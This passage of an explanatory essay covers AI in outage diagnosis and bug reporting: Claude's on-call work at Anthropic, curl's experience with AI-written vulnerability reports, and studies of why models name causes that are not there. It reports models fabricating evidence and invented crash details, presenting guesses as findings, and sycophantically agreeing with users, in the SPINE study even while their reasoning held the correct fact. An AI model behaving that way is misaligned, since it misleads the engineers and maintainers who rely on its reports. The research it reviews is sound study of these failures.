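A more general instruction might help, such as one requiring Claude to compare user requests with total requests before blaming demand. Palcuie doesn't report trying one. Experience with DiagGuard, the set of checks for cloud agents, suggests that such an instruction would help Claude more with gathering the right evidence than with interpreting it.

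Palcuie describes asking Claude about the graph but doesn't say whether it could also look up the cache hit rate. If it had only the graph, a surge in demand was a reasonable guess, and the mistake was to present that guess as a finding and recommend more servers based on it. People make this mistake too. Palcuie admits that engineers are quick to blame the latest release when they see two lines move together.

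### How Claude traced server errors to fraud

Claude did much better on New Year's Eve 2025, when internal server errors began to rise on Claude Opus 4.5. This time it could query Anthropic's data and search its code. Palcuie had also written it a guide to how requests move through the company's systems, and a shared company file explained where to find the important data.

Claude queried the last hour of errors and found that the image-processing code was failing. That code had run for weeks without triggering the error before that night, so a new release probably wasn't the cause. Claude then opened several failing requests. The first contained 22 images and a PDF, and the failure turned out to depend on the number 22.

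Next, Claude looked up who was sending such requests and found about 200 accounts, all of which had started at roughly the same time. They belonged to a group of about 4,000 accounts with the same email provider and the same pattern of addresses, created at nine a minute. The other 3,800 had been dormant since 28 December and had sent no requests. Claude concluded that this was fraud and told Palcuie to stop looking at the server errors.

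Palcuie says he would have looked only at the errors, reported a bug to the team responsible for the API (the interface through which programs use Claude), and never called in the account-abuse team. But the bug was real and needed fixing even if every account was fraudulent. The errors occurred only because the code was faulty and somebody was sending 22 images.

### Gathering signals and interpreting them

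Palcuie uses the OODA loop to explain the difference between his good and bad experiences. A US Air Force colonel devised the loop to explain why some fighter pilots beat others who had better aircraft. The letters stand for observe, orient, decide and act. In an outage, an engineer observes by collecting logs and metrics, orients by working out what they mean, decides on a remedy, acts on it, and then starts again by observing the result.

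Palcuie considers Claude superhuman at observing. It can query many systems at once, rarely makes a mistake in the query language, and doesn't get bored after thousands of lines of logs. In another incident, programs on the servers that handle prefill were crashing. A colleague who had been on the team for two or three months and wasn't yet trained for on-call work pointed Claude at the logs. Claude found the file and line where the crash occurred before Palcuie had finished reading two pages of logs. That didn't explain why the crashes had started, and Claude went on to check whether a new release had preceded them.

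Palcuie thinks Claude can't be trusted to orient, and the lost cache is his example. He puts the fraud case under observing, but it doesn't fit neatly there, because Claude had to interpret the dormant accounts to conclude that they were fraudulent. A better explanation of the two outcomes may be that in the fraud case each query could have contradicted Claude's current theory, whereas in the cache case Claude seems to have stopped at the first explanation that fitted the graph.

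Palcuie uses Claude to search widely but leaves the conclusion to people. When an alert fires, he gives Claude the query behind it and asks it to break the numbers down by region or error type and compare them with last week's. He also has it list everything that changed just before the incident. Claude tends to announce that it has found the root cause, but he treats its answer as a few possibilities to investigate. If one is a release that is easy to reverse, he reverses it and checks whether the errors fall.

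Palcuie is particularly wary of postmortems written by Claude, which tends to settle on a single cause and lacks the history of the system, such as why nobody ever tested the backup database. His team tells Claude to mark anything uncertain with a to-do for a human, and nobody treats the document as official until people have resolved every to-do. He has seen unchecked postmortems spread inside a company and distort what people believe about past outages. If a model later uses them as evidence, it can repeat their mistakes.

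### Claude as first responder for failed builds

A later account from another team at the company is much more positive. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes how Claude responds first to failures in the systems that automatically build, test and release the company's code. The median wait for Claude's first analysis is 14 minutes, and in its quickest first reports Claude has named the root cause within 4 minutes.

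In one case, a colleague reported at 10 pm that about 44 tests on a new service weren't running. Claude found that the tests had disappeared that morning when somebody turned on a feature flag, a switch that changes how software behaves without a new release. It said the flag was safe to turn off. The colleague turned it off, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the error rate was back to normal.

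The team relies heavily on written guidance. One investigation guide runs to 617 lines for a single class of bug. The engineer who built the system worked through an incident with Claude step by step, then had Claude write the guide from that experience. Claude also keeps a log called lessons.md, where it records the cause of each resolved incident, the fix and anything else worth remembering. It reads the log at the start of every investigation, and the team moves recurring patterns into the guides.

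This doesn't contradict Palcuie, who accepts that a note can help with a known type of outage. Some entries are more general, such as "query the data first, then theorize", which Claude wrote after the engineer had drawn a conclusion from a configuration file without checking the metrics. That habit could have prevented the capacity diagnosis, but Anthropic provides no evidence on whether it helps with unfamiliar failures.

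Build failures may also be easier to diagnose than overloads. A recent change had caused the missing tests, and turning the flag off both fixed the problem and tested the explanation. In an overload, errors can cause retries that cause more errors, and several remedies can work whatever the original cause.

Anthropic's account is also an advertisement for Claude Tag, the product that runs the responder, and includes instructions for buying and installing it. Anthropic concedes that Claude "doesn't always get it right the first time" but gives no rate of wrong diagnoses. The 14 minutes measure how soon Claude posts an analysis, whether or not it is correct. The team could measure accuracy by counting how often Claude's first analysis named a different cause from the one the team eventually established.

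Claude adds to the log automatically, so the log carries the same risk that Palcuie describes for postmortems. If Claude recorded a lost cache as a capacity shortage, it would start its next investigation from that mistake. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone checks each entry before Claude uses it.

### What a wrong explanation does to its reader

Palcuie has seen the cache outage often enough to reject the capacity explanation, but he expects a new colleague to accept it immediately. An experiment on students suggests he is right to worry. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) had 24 undergraduates who knew only the basics of machine learning debug two programs that train models. Each program contained four planted errors, and each student had 10 to 15 minutes per program.

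Each student used a different chatbot for each of the two programs. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and received a list of the student's likely misconceptions, which another model had compiled with access to the solutions. The researchers instructed one chatbot to agree with the student's beliefs. The other had no such instruction and usually corrected the mistakes.

They scored the repaired programs by F1, here a measure of how accurately the trained model classified new data:

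improvement = (student's F1 − original F1) / (best F1 − original F1)

If the original program scored 0.40 and a fully repaired one scored 0.80, a student who reached 0.60 would have made a 50% improvement. The average improvement was 49.3% with the correcting chatbot and 4.8% with the agreeable one. The 4.8% is statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. Individual results varied widely, but the difference between the chatbots is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003).

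The students brought misconceptions to both chatbots about equally often and relied on both to a similar degree. But they spent 47% of their time acting on unhelpful advice with the agreeable chatbot and 3% with the other. One student asked about a problem the program didn't have, received irrelevant code, and spent several rounds trying to make it run. "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot," the student said.

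Most of them didn't notice what was wrong. When asked to compare the chatbots, 12 of the 24 described no difference, and another 5 mentioned only features such as formatting or tone. They rated the two about equally helpful and reliable. They sensed that their programs had improved less with the agreeable chatbot, but some attributed the difference to their own questions.

The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of ordinary sycophancy. Bo and colleagues note that the list of misconceptions made the correcting chatbot better at correcting than a normal one. They also encouraged students to start with their own theories, which gave the other chatbot more mistakes to agree with. That chatbot reinforced mistakes students had already made, whereas in Palcuie's situation Claude would give a new engineer a wrong explanation they hadn't thought of. The study is therefore better evidence that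 novices fail to detect bad advice than that a model can convince them of a new false diagnosis.

A correct explanation doesn't always help either. One student believed a model couldn't be overfitting (learning its training examples too closely) because its data had only six features. The chatbot correctly said it was. The student ignored the suggested fix and later rated the chatbot as unreliable.

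Palcuie relies mainly on experience to avoid mistaking other problems for capacity shortages, and he worries that AI will make that experience harder to get. If Claude handles the easier incidents, junior engineers will get less practice before they face one it can't fix.

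## Vulnerability reports to curl, from fabricated to mostly accurate

Maintainers of an open-source program can't always rely on experience as Palcuie does, because they often have to judge a stranger's explanation of a fault they have never seen. Many of these explanations arrive as vulnerability reports, which claim that an attacker could exploit a flaw in the program.

The best-documented case is curl, a program for transferring data over the internet that runs in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Daniel Stenberg, its founder and lead developer, has published figures on its vulnerability reports for years. In 2025, fewer than one report in twenty described a real vulnerability, and some described crashes in code that didn't exist. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. In October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop*, a post on his blog daniel.haxx.se, that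 fabricated reports had been practically gone since spring, even though every recent report involved AI.

### The first fabricated reports

In April 2019, curl started a bug bounty, which paid outsiders for reporting real vulnerabilities through the website HackerOne. By January 2024 it had received 415 reports, according to Stenberg's *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, of which 64 described vulnerabilities and 77 described ordinary bugs or similar problems. The other two-thirds described neither, but they had rarely wasted much time because they were easy to recognise as invalid.

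Language models made worthless reports harder to recognise. On 28 December 2023, a user reported a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data to a block of memory than it can hold. The report was in good English and proposed a fix. Stenberg read the code three times in nineteen minutes without finding the overflow, then asked the user where it was. The user gave several made-up answers, and Stenberg closed the report that afternoon.

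Maintainers call such reports "AI slop". *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes slop from an ordinary false positive, which usually comes from a scanner with overly broad rules. Slop looks like a careful analysis but relies on invented facts or on steps that don't follow from one another.

### A crash in a function that doesn't exist

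A HackerOne user called evilginx submitted the report *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* to curl on 4 May 2025. HTTP/3, a version of the protocol that carries web pages, can send several streams of data over one connection. Evilginx claimed that a malicious server could tell curl that streams 3 and 7 depended on each other. This loop would supposedly corrupt curl's memory, crash it, and possibly let the attacker run code on the user's computer.

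The report included a test server, a script to launch the attack, and output from a debugger, which shows what a program is doing when it crashes. Several parts of the report look wrong on inspection.

| Part of the report | Problem |
|---|---|
| A crash in the function ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame | The function doesn't exist. |
| Debugger output showing the crash | It appears under the heading "Expected Output" and is fake. |
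| A patch that makes the test server malicious | Its header announces nine extra lines, but it adds five. The file versions it names, 1a2b3c4 and d4e5f6a, look like placeholders. |
| The line "Prepared by:" | No name follows. |

Stenberg described the first two problems in a talk covered by the news site LWN. The missing function was enough to refute the report, and a text search of the source code would have shown in seconds that it didn't exist. Following the report's instructions would also have exposed the problem, because they tell the debugger to pause at that function, which it couldn't have found. Stenberg said he was inexperienced with such reports at the time and spent far too long on this one. The project closed it as "not applicable".

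A text search can expose a fabricated report only if the report names something that doesn't exist. The buffer overflow report was about real code, so Stenberg had to read that code to learn that the flaw wasn't there.

### The fall in valid reports during 2025

Two days after the HTTP/3 report, Willison (2025) published a statement in which Stenberg said curl would require every reporter to disclose whether they had used AI and would instantly ban anyone who submitted slop. Stenberg added that curl had never received a valid security report made with AI's help. One fabricated report contained part of the user's prompt, "and make it sound alarming", according to Slashdot's *Curl Battles Wave of AI-Generated False Vulnerability Reports* (2025).

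Stenberg wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that, by July, about 20% of the year's reports were slop and about 5% were genuine vulnerabilities. Each report occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. Eight reports had arrived in the previous week, and some members of the security team might have only three hours a week for curl.

*The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) says that the share of vulnerability reports to curl that were confirmed fell from above 15% in previous years to below 5% from the start of 2025.

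Obvious slop can't explain most of this fall. Suppose a project gets 100 reports, 15 of them genuine, and then receives enough slop for it to make up 20% of the total. That takes 25 more reports, and the genuine share falls to

15 / 125 = 12%

The share of reports that identified real vulnerabilities would fall to 5% only if the total reached 300 with no more vulnerabilities found. Stenberg suspected that AI had also misled many of the people whose reports weren't obvious slop. He thought that researchers might already have found the easiest vulnerabilities, and he complained about people who exaggerated minor findings. The numbers are also small, since at about two reports a week, 5% of the reports from the first half of 2025 is only about three vulnerabilities.

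### Good AI reports before the bounty ended

AI tools started finding real vulnerabilities in curl while the slop was still arriving. On 11 August 2025, Google's Big Sleep team sent the first accurate report that seemed to rely on AI. In September, the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent more than 200 potential problems, most of which he had found with ZeroPath, an AI code analyser. He later sent more, as did Stanislav Fort of the security company Aisle. Stenberg (2025) told curl's mailing list that by 17 October the maintainers had examined 809 of these findings and fixed about 15%. The rest included false positives and many minor issues that they didn't think were worth changing.

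According to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*, two of the six reports curl received in one week that December were clearly slop and one was a real problem. AI tools had found all three vulnerabilities then waiting for publication.

The best and worst AI reports arrived in the same months. AI tools could already find real flaws, but many reporters used ordinary chatbots or didn't check the answers. Better models therefore can't fully explain the difference between good and bad reports in 2025.

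### What changed in spring 2026?

The bounty ended on 31 January 2026, after paying over $100,000 for 87 vulnerabilities. The project also moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub, but found GitHub inadequate for handling them and returned to HackerOne in March, still without payments. According to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos*, the reports changed from that point. By late April, they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and the share confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered to 15–16%.

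At least four things had changed or were changing: the payments, the reporting channel, the AI tools, and the evidence reporters attached. Some are easier to rule out than others.

The reporting channel probably mattered least, since slop didn't come back when curl returned to HackerOne. The effect of payments is harder to judge. HackerOne's figures for 2025 show no meaningful increase in reports to other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, so bounties alone don't cause a surge. Ending curl's bounties didn't reduce the total number of reports, but it may have driven away the people who sent slop while others with better tools took their place.

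The strongest evidence that better tools explain the change comes from outside curl. When Stenberg asked on the social network Mastodon, people from 27 other projects, including Firefox, Django and the Linux kernel, said they were seeing the same trend. Those projects are unlikely to have all changed their payments and reporting channels in the same few months. The poll was informal, though, and people who had noticed the trend were probably more likely to answer.

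Reports now often include a good reproducer, a script or program that triggers the reported flaw. Writing one used to be difficult, but Stenberg says it now takes a prompt or two. An agent that runs its own reproducer can find out that a flaw isn't real before anyone reports it, and AnyPoC, a system for checking bug reports, depends on such tests. The effect of this testing on accuracy can't be separated from the effect of better models, because better models made reproducers easy to write.

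Better tools are probably the main cause, but curl's figures can't show how much ending the bounty contributed. Measuring that would require comparing curl with similar projects that kept paying bounties, using the share of fabricated reports and not just the total number.

### What the unconfirmed reports contain

Reports outside the confirmed 15–16% aren't necessarily invented. They may describe a real bug that doesn't endanger anyone, behaviour that the documentation already warns about, or a flaw that somebody else has already reported.

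In one week in April 2026, curl received seven vulnerability reports and confirmed one. Stenberg (2026) wrote that the unconfirmed reports from around that time were often "just bugs" or cases where the documentation was unclear.

The confirmed rate was about the same before the slop as after it, but the rest of the reports had become much more useful.

| Reports | Vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
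|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to January 2024 (415 reports) | 15% | 19% | 66% |
| 2026 | 15–16% | about 43% | about 41% |
| Anthropic's scanner, November 2026 (45 findings) | 11% | 80% | 9% |

The 2026 row is approximate because the first figure is from April and the second is an average Stenberg gave in November. Together, the two figures suggest that nearly 60% of reports described a real problem, up from about a third before 2024.

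The last row comes from *curl on OSS-Scanner*, which covers Anthropic's free service for scanning open-source projects. The service reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl. The maintainers confirmed 5 (11%), treated 36 as ordinary bugs and decided that 3 weren't bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its proposed patch would have created the vulnerability it described. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but classified bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. The project had become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so the 11% isn't fully comparable with the earlier rates.

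### Five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in the Mythos scan

An earlier scan shows that a model's own labels can be unreliable. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos because of the model's ability to find security flaws. Somebody with access used it to scan curl's 178,000 lines of code, and on 6 May the project received a report listing five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities".

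Curl's security team investigated the five reported vulnerabilities for several hours and confirmed one, which was low severity. Another was an ordinary bug. The other three were false positives because they described limitations that curl's documentation already covers.

According to the scan's notes on method, which Stenberg quotes, "confirmed" meant that the main session had checked a candidate against the source code before recording it. Several instances of the model had found the candidates by reading files in parallel. But source code shows only what a program does, and deciding whether that is a flaw may require the documentation. The three false positives resemble the harmless conditions that agents reported as faults in FaulT-Bench.

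Two of the five findings were real problems, and one of those was a vulnerability. The report was more accurate about the bugs that it didn't call vulnerabilities. There were about twenty of these, with barely any false positives.

Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been mainly marketing. Other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, although he acknowledged that they had started with easier bugs. In June, Stenberg (2026) reported a similar result from a week-long review by an engineer at the security company Trail of Bits, in cooperation with OpenAI. The review produced 22 issues, and the project was treating one as a confirmed vulnerability.

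On 15 September, Anthropic reported a flaw in curl's HTTP/2 uploads that it had found with its scanner. Curl continued to use memory after releasing it, and under rare conditions a malicious server could exploit this to run its own code. Stenberg called the flaw one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time. The report included a complete environment for reproducing the attack, and the security team confirmed the flaw within hours. The Mythos scan in May had covered HTTP/2 and reported no memory-safety vulnerabilities, so it missed this one if the flaw was already in the code.

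### Why reviewers reject security reports

Most of curl's reasons for rejecting reports also apply elsewhere. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examines 9,942 public HackerOne reports, 1,400 of which reviewers had judged invalid, and lists reasons for rejection drawn from one common type of report. Some reports described intended behaviour, a harmless disclosure or a fault in somebody else's software. Others fell outside the bounty's rules, repeated an earlier report or described something that reviewers couldn't reproduce. Reviewers can reject a vulnerability invented by a model for several of these reasons, but most of the reasons can also apply to reports in which nothing was invented.

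The researchers also tested whether models could do the reviewers' job. GPT-5 recognised 91% of the valid reports but only 28% of the invalid ones. Its overall accuracy was 82%, lower than it would have been if it had accepted every report, because about 86% of them were valid.

GPT-5 would have been even less useful at curl, where most reports are invalid. If 15 of 100 reports described real vulnerabilities, GPT-5 would accept about 14 of those and about 62 of the other 85 at the same error rates, so the maintainers would still have to read about 76 reports.

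The test was hard because GPT-5 had only the text of each report and couldn't search the source code for a missing function. The human verdicts were also imperfect, because when two reports were nearly identical, reviewers tended to favour the one from the person with the better reputation.

### Is curl typical?

Curl's experience could be unusual, since it receives security reports and used to pay for them. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined 120,918 bug reports of all kinds, opened between January 2024 and September 2026 in 101 popular open-source projects. Two language models labelled the reports, and people resolved the disagreements.

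The share of reports that involved AI rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. These figures are probably too low, because they include only reports whose text or discussion gave some sign of AI. In most of these reports, a person had run into a problem and used AI to explain it or write it up. In about 13%, AI had found the bug, usually by reading source code.

Half of the reports with AI involvement contained nearly all the information a maintainer needs, compared with a third of the others. The gap was still about nine percentage points among reports from the same project and quarter. But when maintainers reached a verdict, they confirmed both kinds at about the same rate (the 0.37-point difference was too small to be meaningful).

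Reports of bugs that AI had discovered had a confirmed share about 11 percentage points lower, and the rejected ones were more likely to contain incorrect claims. Of the 160 reports of AI-discovered bugs that projects closed within 90 days, 96 had no clear outcome, and 71 of those had no comments.

As at curl, reports improved over time. Among AI-involved reports with a verdict, the valid share rose by about 4.9 percentage points per quarter. But the share without a clear verdict also rose, from 43% in 2024 to 52% in 2026, and nobody knows how many of those were valid.

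Maintainers rejected eight of the 34 reproducers that were explicitly AI-generated (23.53%), compared with 5.14% of the others. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain because there were so few AI-generated reproducers.

The study also found that reports in which AI had helped to reproduce the bug were more likely to be valid. This is compatible with the previous result if a working reproducer is good evidence but a generated one often doesn't work. Reporters can check whether a reproducer works by running it. Liu and colleagues did this for 53 bugs they had found with AI and fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs until something fails. By the time of writing, maintainers had accepted 37 and rejected 2. Fuzzing starts from an observed failure, though, so these reports had an advantage over ones based only on reading the code.

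Even a valid report can contain a wrong explanation. Maintainers rejected about a third of the technical claims in reports they confirmed, because the reporter or the model had misdescribed a real bug.

### Real bugs that nobody fixes

A report can be true even if the maintainer ignores it. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) measured how much being ignored can differ from being false. The study listed 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed in 20 open-source projects during the 18 months after 1 January 2025, then had ten models search copies of the projects from that date for bugs.

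For each model, at most 8.1% of its findings matched a bug that maintainers had fixed. Counting the rest as false would probably understate the models' accuracy, because other models tested a sample of the unmatched findings and judged 84% of them real. The judges were told to demonstrate each bug with a running test on realistic input. A human who independently graded some of the findings agreed with them in 93% of the cases where both reached a verdict.

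For a typical set of 100 findings, this means roughly the following:

- 7 match a bug that maintainers fixed within 18 months.
- 78 are real bugs that they didn't fix in that time.
- 15 are false.

For three of the nine models in this check, only 64 to 73% of the findings were real. The researchers estimate that more than two-thirds of the real bugs would remain unfixed for at least ten years at the maintainers' current pace.

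The models tended to find small logical errors, such as a wrong comparison, while maintainers more often fixed code that failed to handle some kind of input. One likely reason is that users notice those failures more. Stenberg similarly observes that AI tends to find problems in curl that no user has ever run into. Some reports rely on combinations of options that nobody is likely to use.

Accurate reports can still overload a project. By late May 2026, curl was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the rate of 2024, and in July the maintainers refused all vulnerability reports for a month so they could rest. Since 26 October they have asked reporters to post minor vulnerabilities publicly on GitHub, partly so more people can help. Of the 45 findings from Anthropic's scanner, 41 were real problems, and 11 of the bugs were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote about them. He may withdraw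 curl from the service if its findings remain so trivial.

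## Why models name a cause when they should report none

A model asked about a healthy network, an already fixed bug or a flaw that was never in curl should answer that there is nothing to repair. It often names a cause instead. It may take the reported fault for granted, or its training may have rewarded it for always giving an answer. A wrong diagnosis in the report may also mislead it, or it may find something odd but unrelated to the complaint.

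More than one of these explanations can be true, but they predict different mistakes and call for different remedies. For example, training a model to contradict its users will do little for an agent that has already disproved the user's claim.

### Taking the reported fault for granted

The question "Why does the gateway keep failing?" presupposes that the gateway fails. If models accept such presuppositions, we would expect them to explain any fault the user asserts, whether or not it exists, and to be misled more by firmer assertions.

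Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, found that models often fail to challenge false claims that a question presupposes. They took about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge and wrote questions that presupposed each claim to varying degrees, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with supporting evidence. They tested models current in December 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini. With reasoning on, the models failed to challenge 26 to 42% of the false claims overall, and 37 to 70% when the user demanded an article. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by only 2 to 11 percentage points.

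The researchers also read 240 answers in which two open models had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model had first expressed doubt in its reasoning. In about 12%, the model made up evidence, almost always when the user had asked for evidence-based text. The curl reporter who told a model to "make it sound alarming" made a similar request.

Newer models rarely accept a false presupposition in their first answer, but they often give in if the user keeps arguing. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) put 100 questions with false presuppositions to four commercial models. Another model played a user who was sure the presupposition was true and kept finding new arguments for it, for up to 25 turns.

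| Model | Missed the mistake in its first answer | Failed by turn 5 | Failed by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 25% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 42% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 50% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 97% |

Three of these models have visible reasoning. In 50 to 83% of the cases where one of them gave in, its reasoning still contained the correct fact. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, had explained that traffic lights detect the metal in cars. At turn 12 it agreed with the user that the lights weigh the cars, although its reasoning described agreeing as a lie.

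A trouble ticket is usually a single message, so the first answers better indicate how a model will handle a ticket. The later turns are more relevant to an engineer who argues with a chat assistant during an outage.

Models also overlook flawed premises when they write code. In *Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced FPBench, a set of 1,800 short programming problems, each with a deliberate flaw. Some have a misleading comment or hint, and others lack a necessary detail. Of the 15 models they tested, all from 2025 or earlier, DeepSeek-R1 reported the flaw without a reminder most often, in 57% of cases, and OpenAI's o4-mini did so least often, in 12%.

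Telling the models to check the premises before answering raised o4-mini's rate of reporting flaws to 71% and GPT-4.1's from 23% to 81%. The models could evidently detect many of the flaws but either didn't look for them or didn't mention them. The instruction also made GPT-4.1's answers about three-quarters longer. These rates cover only flawed problems, so they don't show whether the instruction also made the models report flaws in sound problems. It may have, since the abstain-or-fix instruction in FixedBench reduced needed edits along with unneeded ones.

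In most of the false alarms in FaulT-Bench, agents disproved the reported symptom and then blamed something else, so deference to the user can't explain them. Tickets from confident reporters also did no more harm than the standard tickets. But deference could still have a weaker effect, where an agent rejects the reported symptom but still assumes that something must be wrong.

The tickets partly support this. In an example from Tseng and colleagues, the writer of the standard ticket asks the agent to confirm the fault, which allows the answer that there isn't one. The novice asks somebody to "work out what keeps cutting out", which assumes there is a fault. However, the confident layperson also assumes a fault and demands a repair, and agents handled such tickets as well as the standard ones.

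### Rewards for giving an answer

Suppose a test gives one point for the right cause and nothing for a wrong cause or for "I don't know". An agent has narrowed an outage down to five components but can't tell which one failed. A guess earns a fifth of a point on average, so the agent should always guess.

If the test deducts *c* points for a wrong cause, a guess that has probability *p* of being right earns on average

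p − (1 − p) × c

If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses c points, the expected score from guessing is above zero only if *p*, the probability of being right, is greater than c / (1 + c). The agent should therefore guess only when it is more than 50% sure if the penalty is one point, or more than 75% sure if the penalty is three points.

Healthy systems are a different problem, because "nothing is wrong" can be the correct answer on a test and earn the point. Suppose an agent's evidence makes it 70% likely that a system is healthy and 10% likely that a certain setting is to blame, with other faults making up the remaining 20%. If every case in the test has a fault, the agent can rule out a healthy system, and the chance that the setting is to blame rises to 10 in 30, or about 33%.

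| Answer | Average score if some systems are healthy | Average score if every system has a fault |
|---|---|---|
| "Nothing is wrong" | 0.70 | 0 |
| "The setting is wrong" | 0.10 | 0.33 |

So a test that includes healthy systems can reward an agent for recognising them, even if it doesn't penalise wrong answers. Most of the cloud and network diagnosis tests described earlier don't include healthy systems.

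The same arithmetic applies to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that this training causes action bias, because most of the coding tasks developers use for it require a change to the code. They didn't test this by training a model on a different mix of tasks.

Some indirect evidence suggests that training can make a model keep to one form of answer even when its instructions ask for more. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis*, tested ThinkFL, a small model that its developers had trained to rank suspect components. The new instructions also asked for the type and time of the fault, but ThinkFL never gave either. FoundRoot, another model with similar training, gave both, so such training doesn't always have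 this effect.

Teaching models to reason may make them less willing to abstain. Sathyanathan and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 test of unanswerable questions by Kirichenko and colleagues, as finding that reasoning models abstained less often. In their own tests, Sathyanathan and colleagues got mixed results. When a claim was partly true, the correct response was neither to agree nor to disagree. Reasoning lowered the share of such responses from 26% to 8% for GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, and from 19% to 5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but raised it slightly for two Qwen models.

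Today's leading models differ greatly in how often they guess. *All evaluations*, a results page from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, includes AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that deducts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. The firm also calculates a "hallucination rate", which is the share of questions a model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it failed to answer correctly.

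| Model | Hallucination rate, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from the firm's November post *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, and the other three come from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, published in October.

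Some leading models rarely guess, so guessing can't be unavoidable for language models. Differences in training most likely explain why other models guess more, although the companies haven't published enough to confirm it. But a low guessing rate doesn't make a model useful, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, has the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' page, at 1%.

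It's also unclear whether these rates predict over-diagnosis. A model that answers "I don't know" when asked for a historical date may still report a fault after 20 tool calls have found nothing wrong with a network.

### A wrong diagnosis in the report

People who report bugs often add their own theory of the cause. In one case, a function should have averaged a score over the labels the user selected, but it always averaged over every label. The reporter thought the average was wrong only when the selection included label 0. A coding agent based its fix on this theory and added a special case for label 0, which didn't fix the bug.

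In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that case in an agent's published work, then planted wrong diagnoses in bug reports from SWE-bench Verified that at least three of five models had solved. For each report, o4-mini wrote a plausible but incorrect explanation of the bug, which the researchers added to the report. GPT-4.1 began the investigation, and the researchers froze the investigation once GPT-4.1 had gathered the relevant information and was ready to act. Each of the other models then took the next step, and o4-mini judged whether that model had accepted the planted diagnosis.

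Among the models that completed the test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted it least often, in 20% of cases, and Qwen2.5-7B most often, in 49%. GPT-4o accepted it in 35%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

The experiment may overstate the effect. Every model started from an investigation that GPT-4.1 had carried out after reading the wrong diagnosis, so the evidence may already have been slanted. Each model took only one step, and some might have detected the mistake if they had gone on to run their changes. The judge agreed with human ratings about 76% of the time in a sample that covered all parts of MIRAGE-Bench.

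Lee and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, though only with a small model, Qwen3-4B. They gave it data from failures in a banking system, sometimes with a worked example of diagnosing another incident.

| Worked example | First answer correct |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Incident with the same faulty component | 56% |
| Incident with the same faulty component, names hidden | 21% |
| Incident with a different faulty component | 9% |

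When the example had a different cause from the incident being diagnosed, 44% of the model's answers still named the component from the example. The model had mostly copied the name and learned little from the method. An agent that starts an investigation by reading notes on past incidents, as Claude does with its lessons.md file at Anthropic, could make the same mistake, though a much stronger model should be less prone to it.

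In FaulT-Bench, by contrast, tickets that blamed the wrong device did no harm on average, probably because the agents could test the reporter's theory on the network.

When the agents raised false alarms on healthy networks, they usually named a different cause from the one in the ticket, and they did worst when the reporter had no firm theory. A misleading diagnosis in the ticket therefore can't explain most of these false alarms either.

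### Something odd in every healthy system

Suppose a monitoring system tracks 200 measurements, and each of them looks abnormal 1% of the time when nothing is wrong. If they vary independently, the chance that at least one looks abnormal at a given moment is

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

With only 20 measurements, it would be about 18%. An agent that takes enough measurements of a healthy system will therefore nearly always find something to blame, and its observation will be accurate.

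Real monitoring can be much worse than this. Lee and colleagues examined ten days of data from the banking system, containing 136 incidents with injected faults. They divided the time outside the incidents into ten-minute windows and ran the software that an existing diagnostic agent uses to select suspicious signals for the model.

| Signal | Flagged in fault-free windows | How often the component was the root cause |
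|---|---|---|
| Slow responses from components IG01 and IG02 | 97–98% | 7–14% of incidents |
| "Allocation Failure" log entries from four servers | 82–87% | 8–15% of incidents with such entries |

The log entries are harmless records of garbage collection, in which a program routinely clears memory it no longer needs. The software picks them up because it searches for words such as "failure". The figures for slow responses are also partly an artefact of the software, which sets the threshold for "slow" from the same window it is checking, so some responses exceed it however fast the system is.

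Memory use on one server was flagged in 97% of fault-free windows for a similar reason. The software calculates how far a reading is from the recent average, measured in standard deviations, and flags anything above three:

score = |reading − average| / standard deviation

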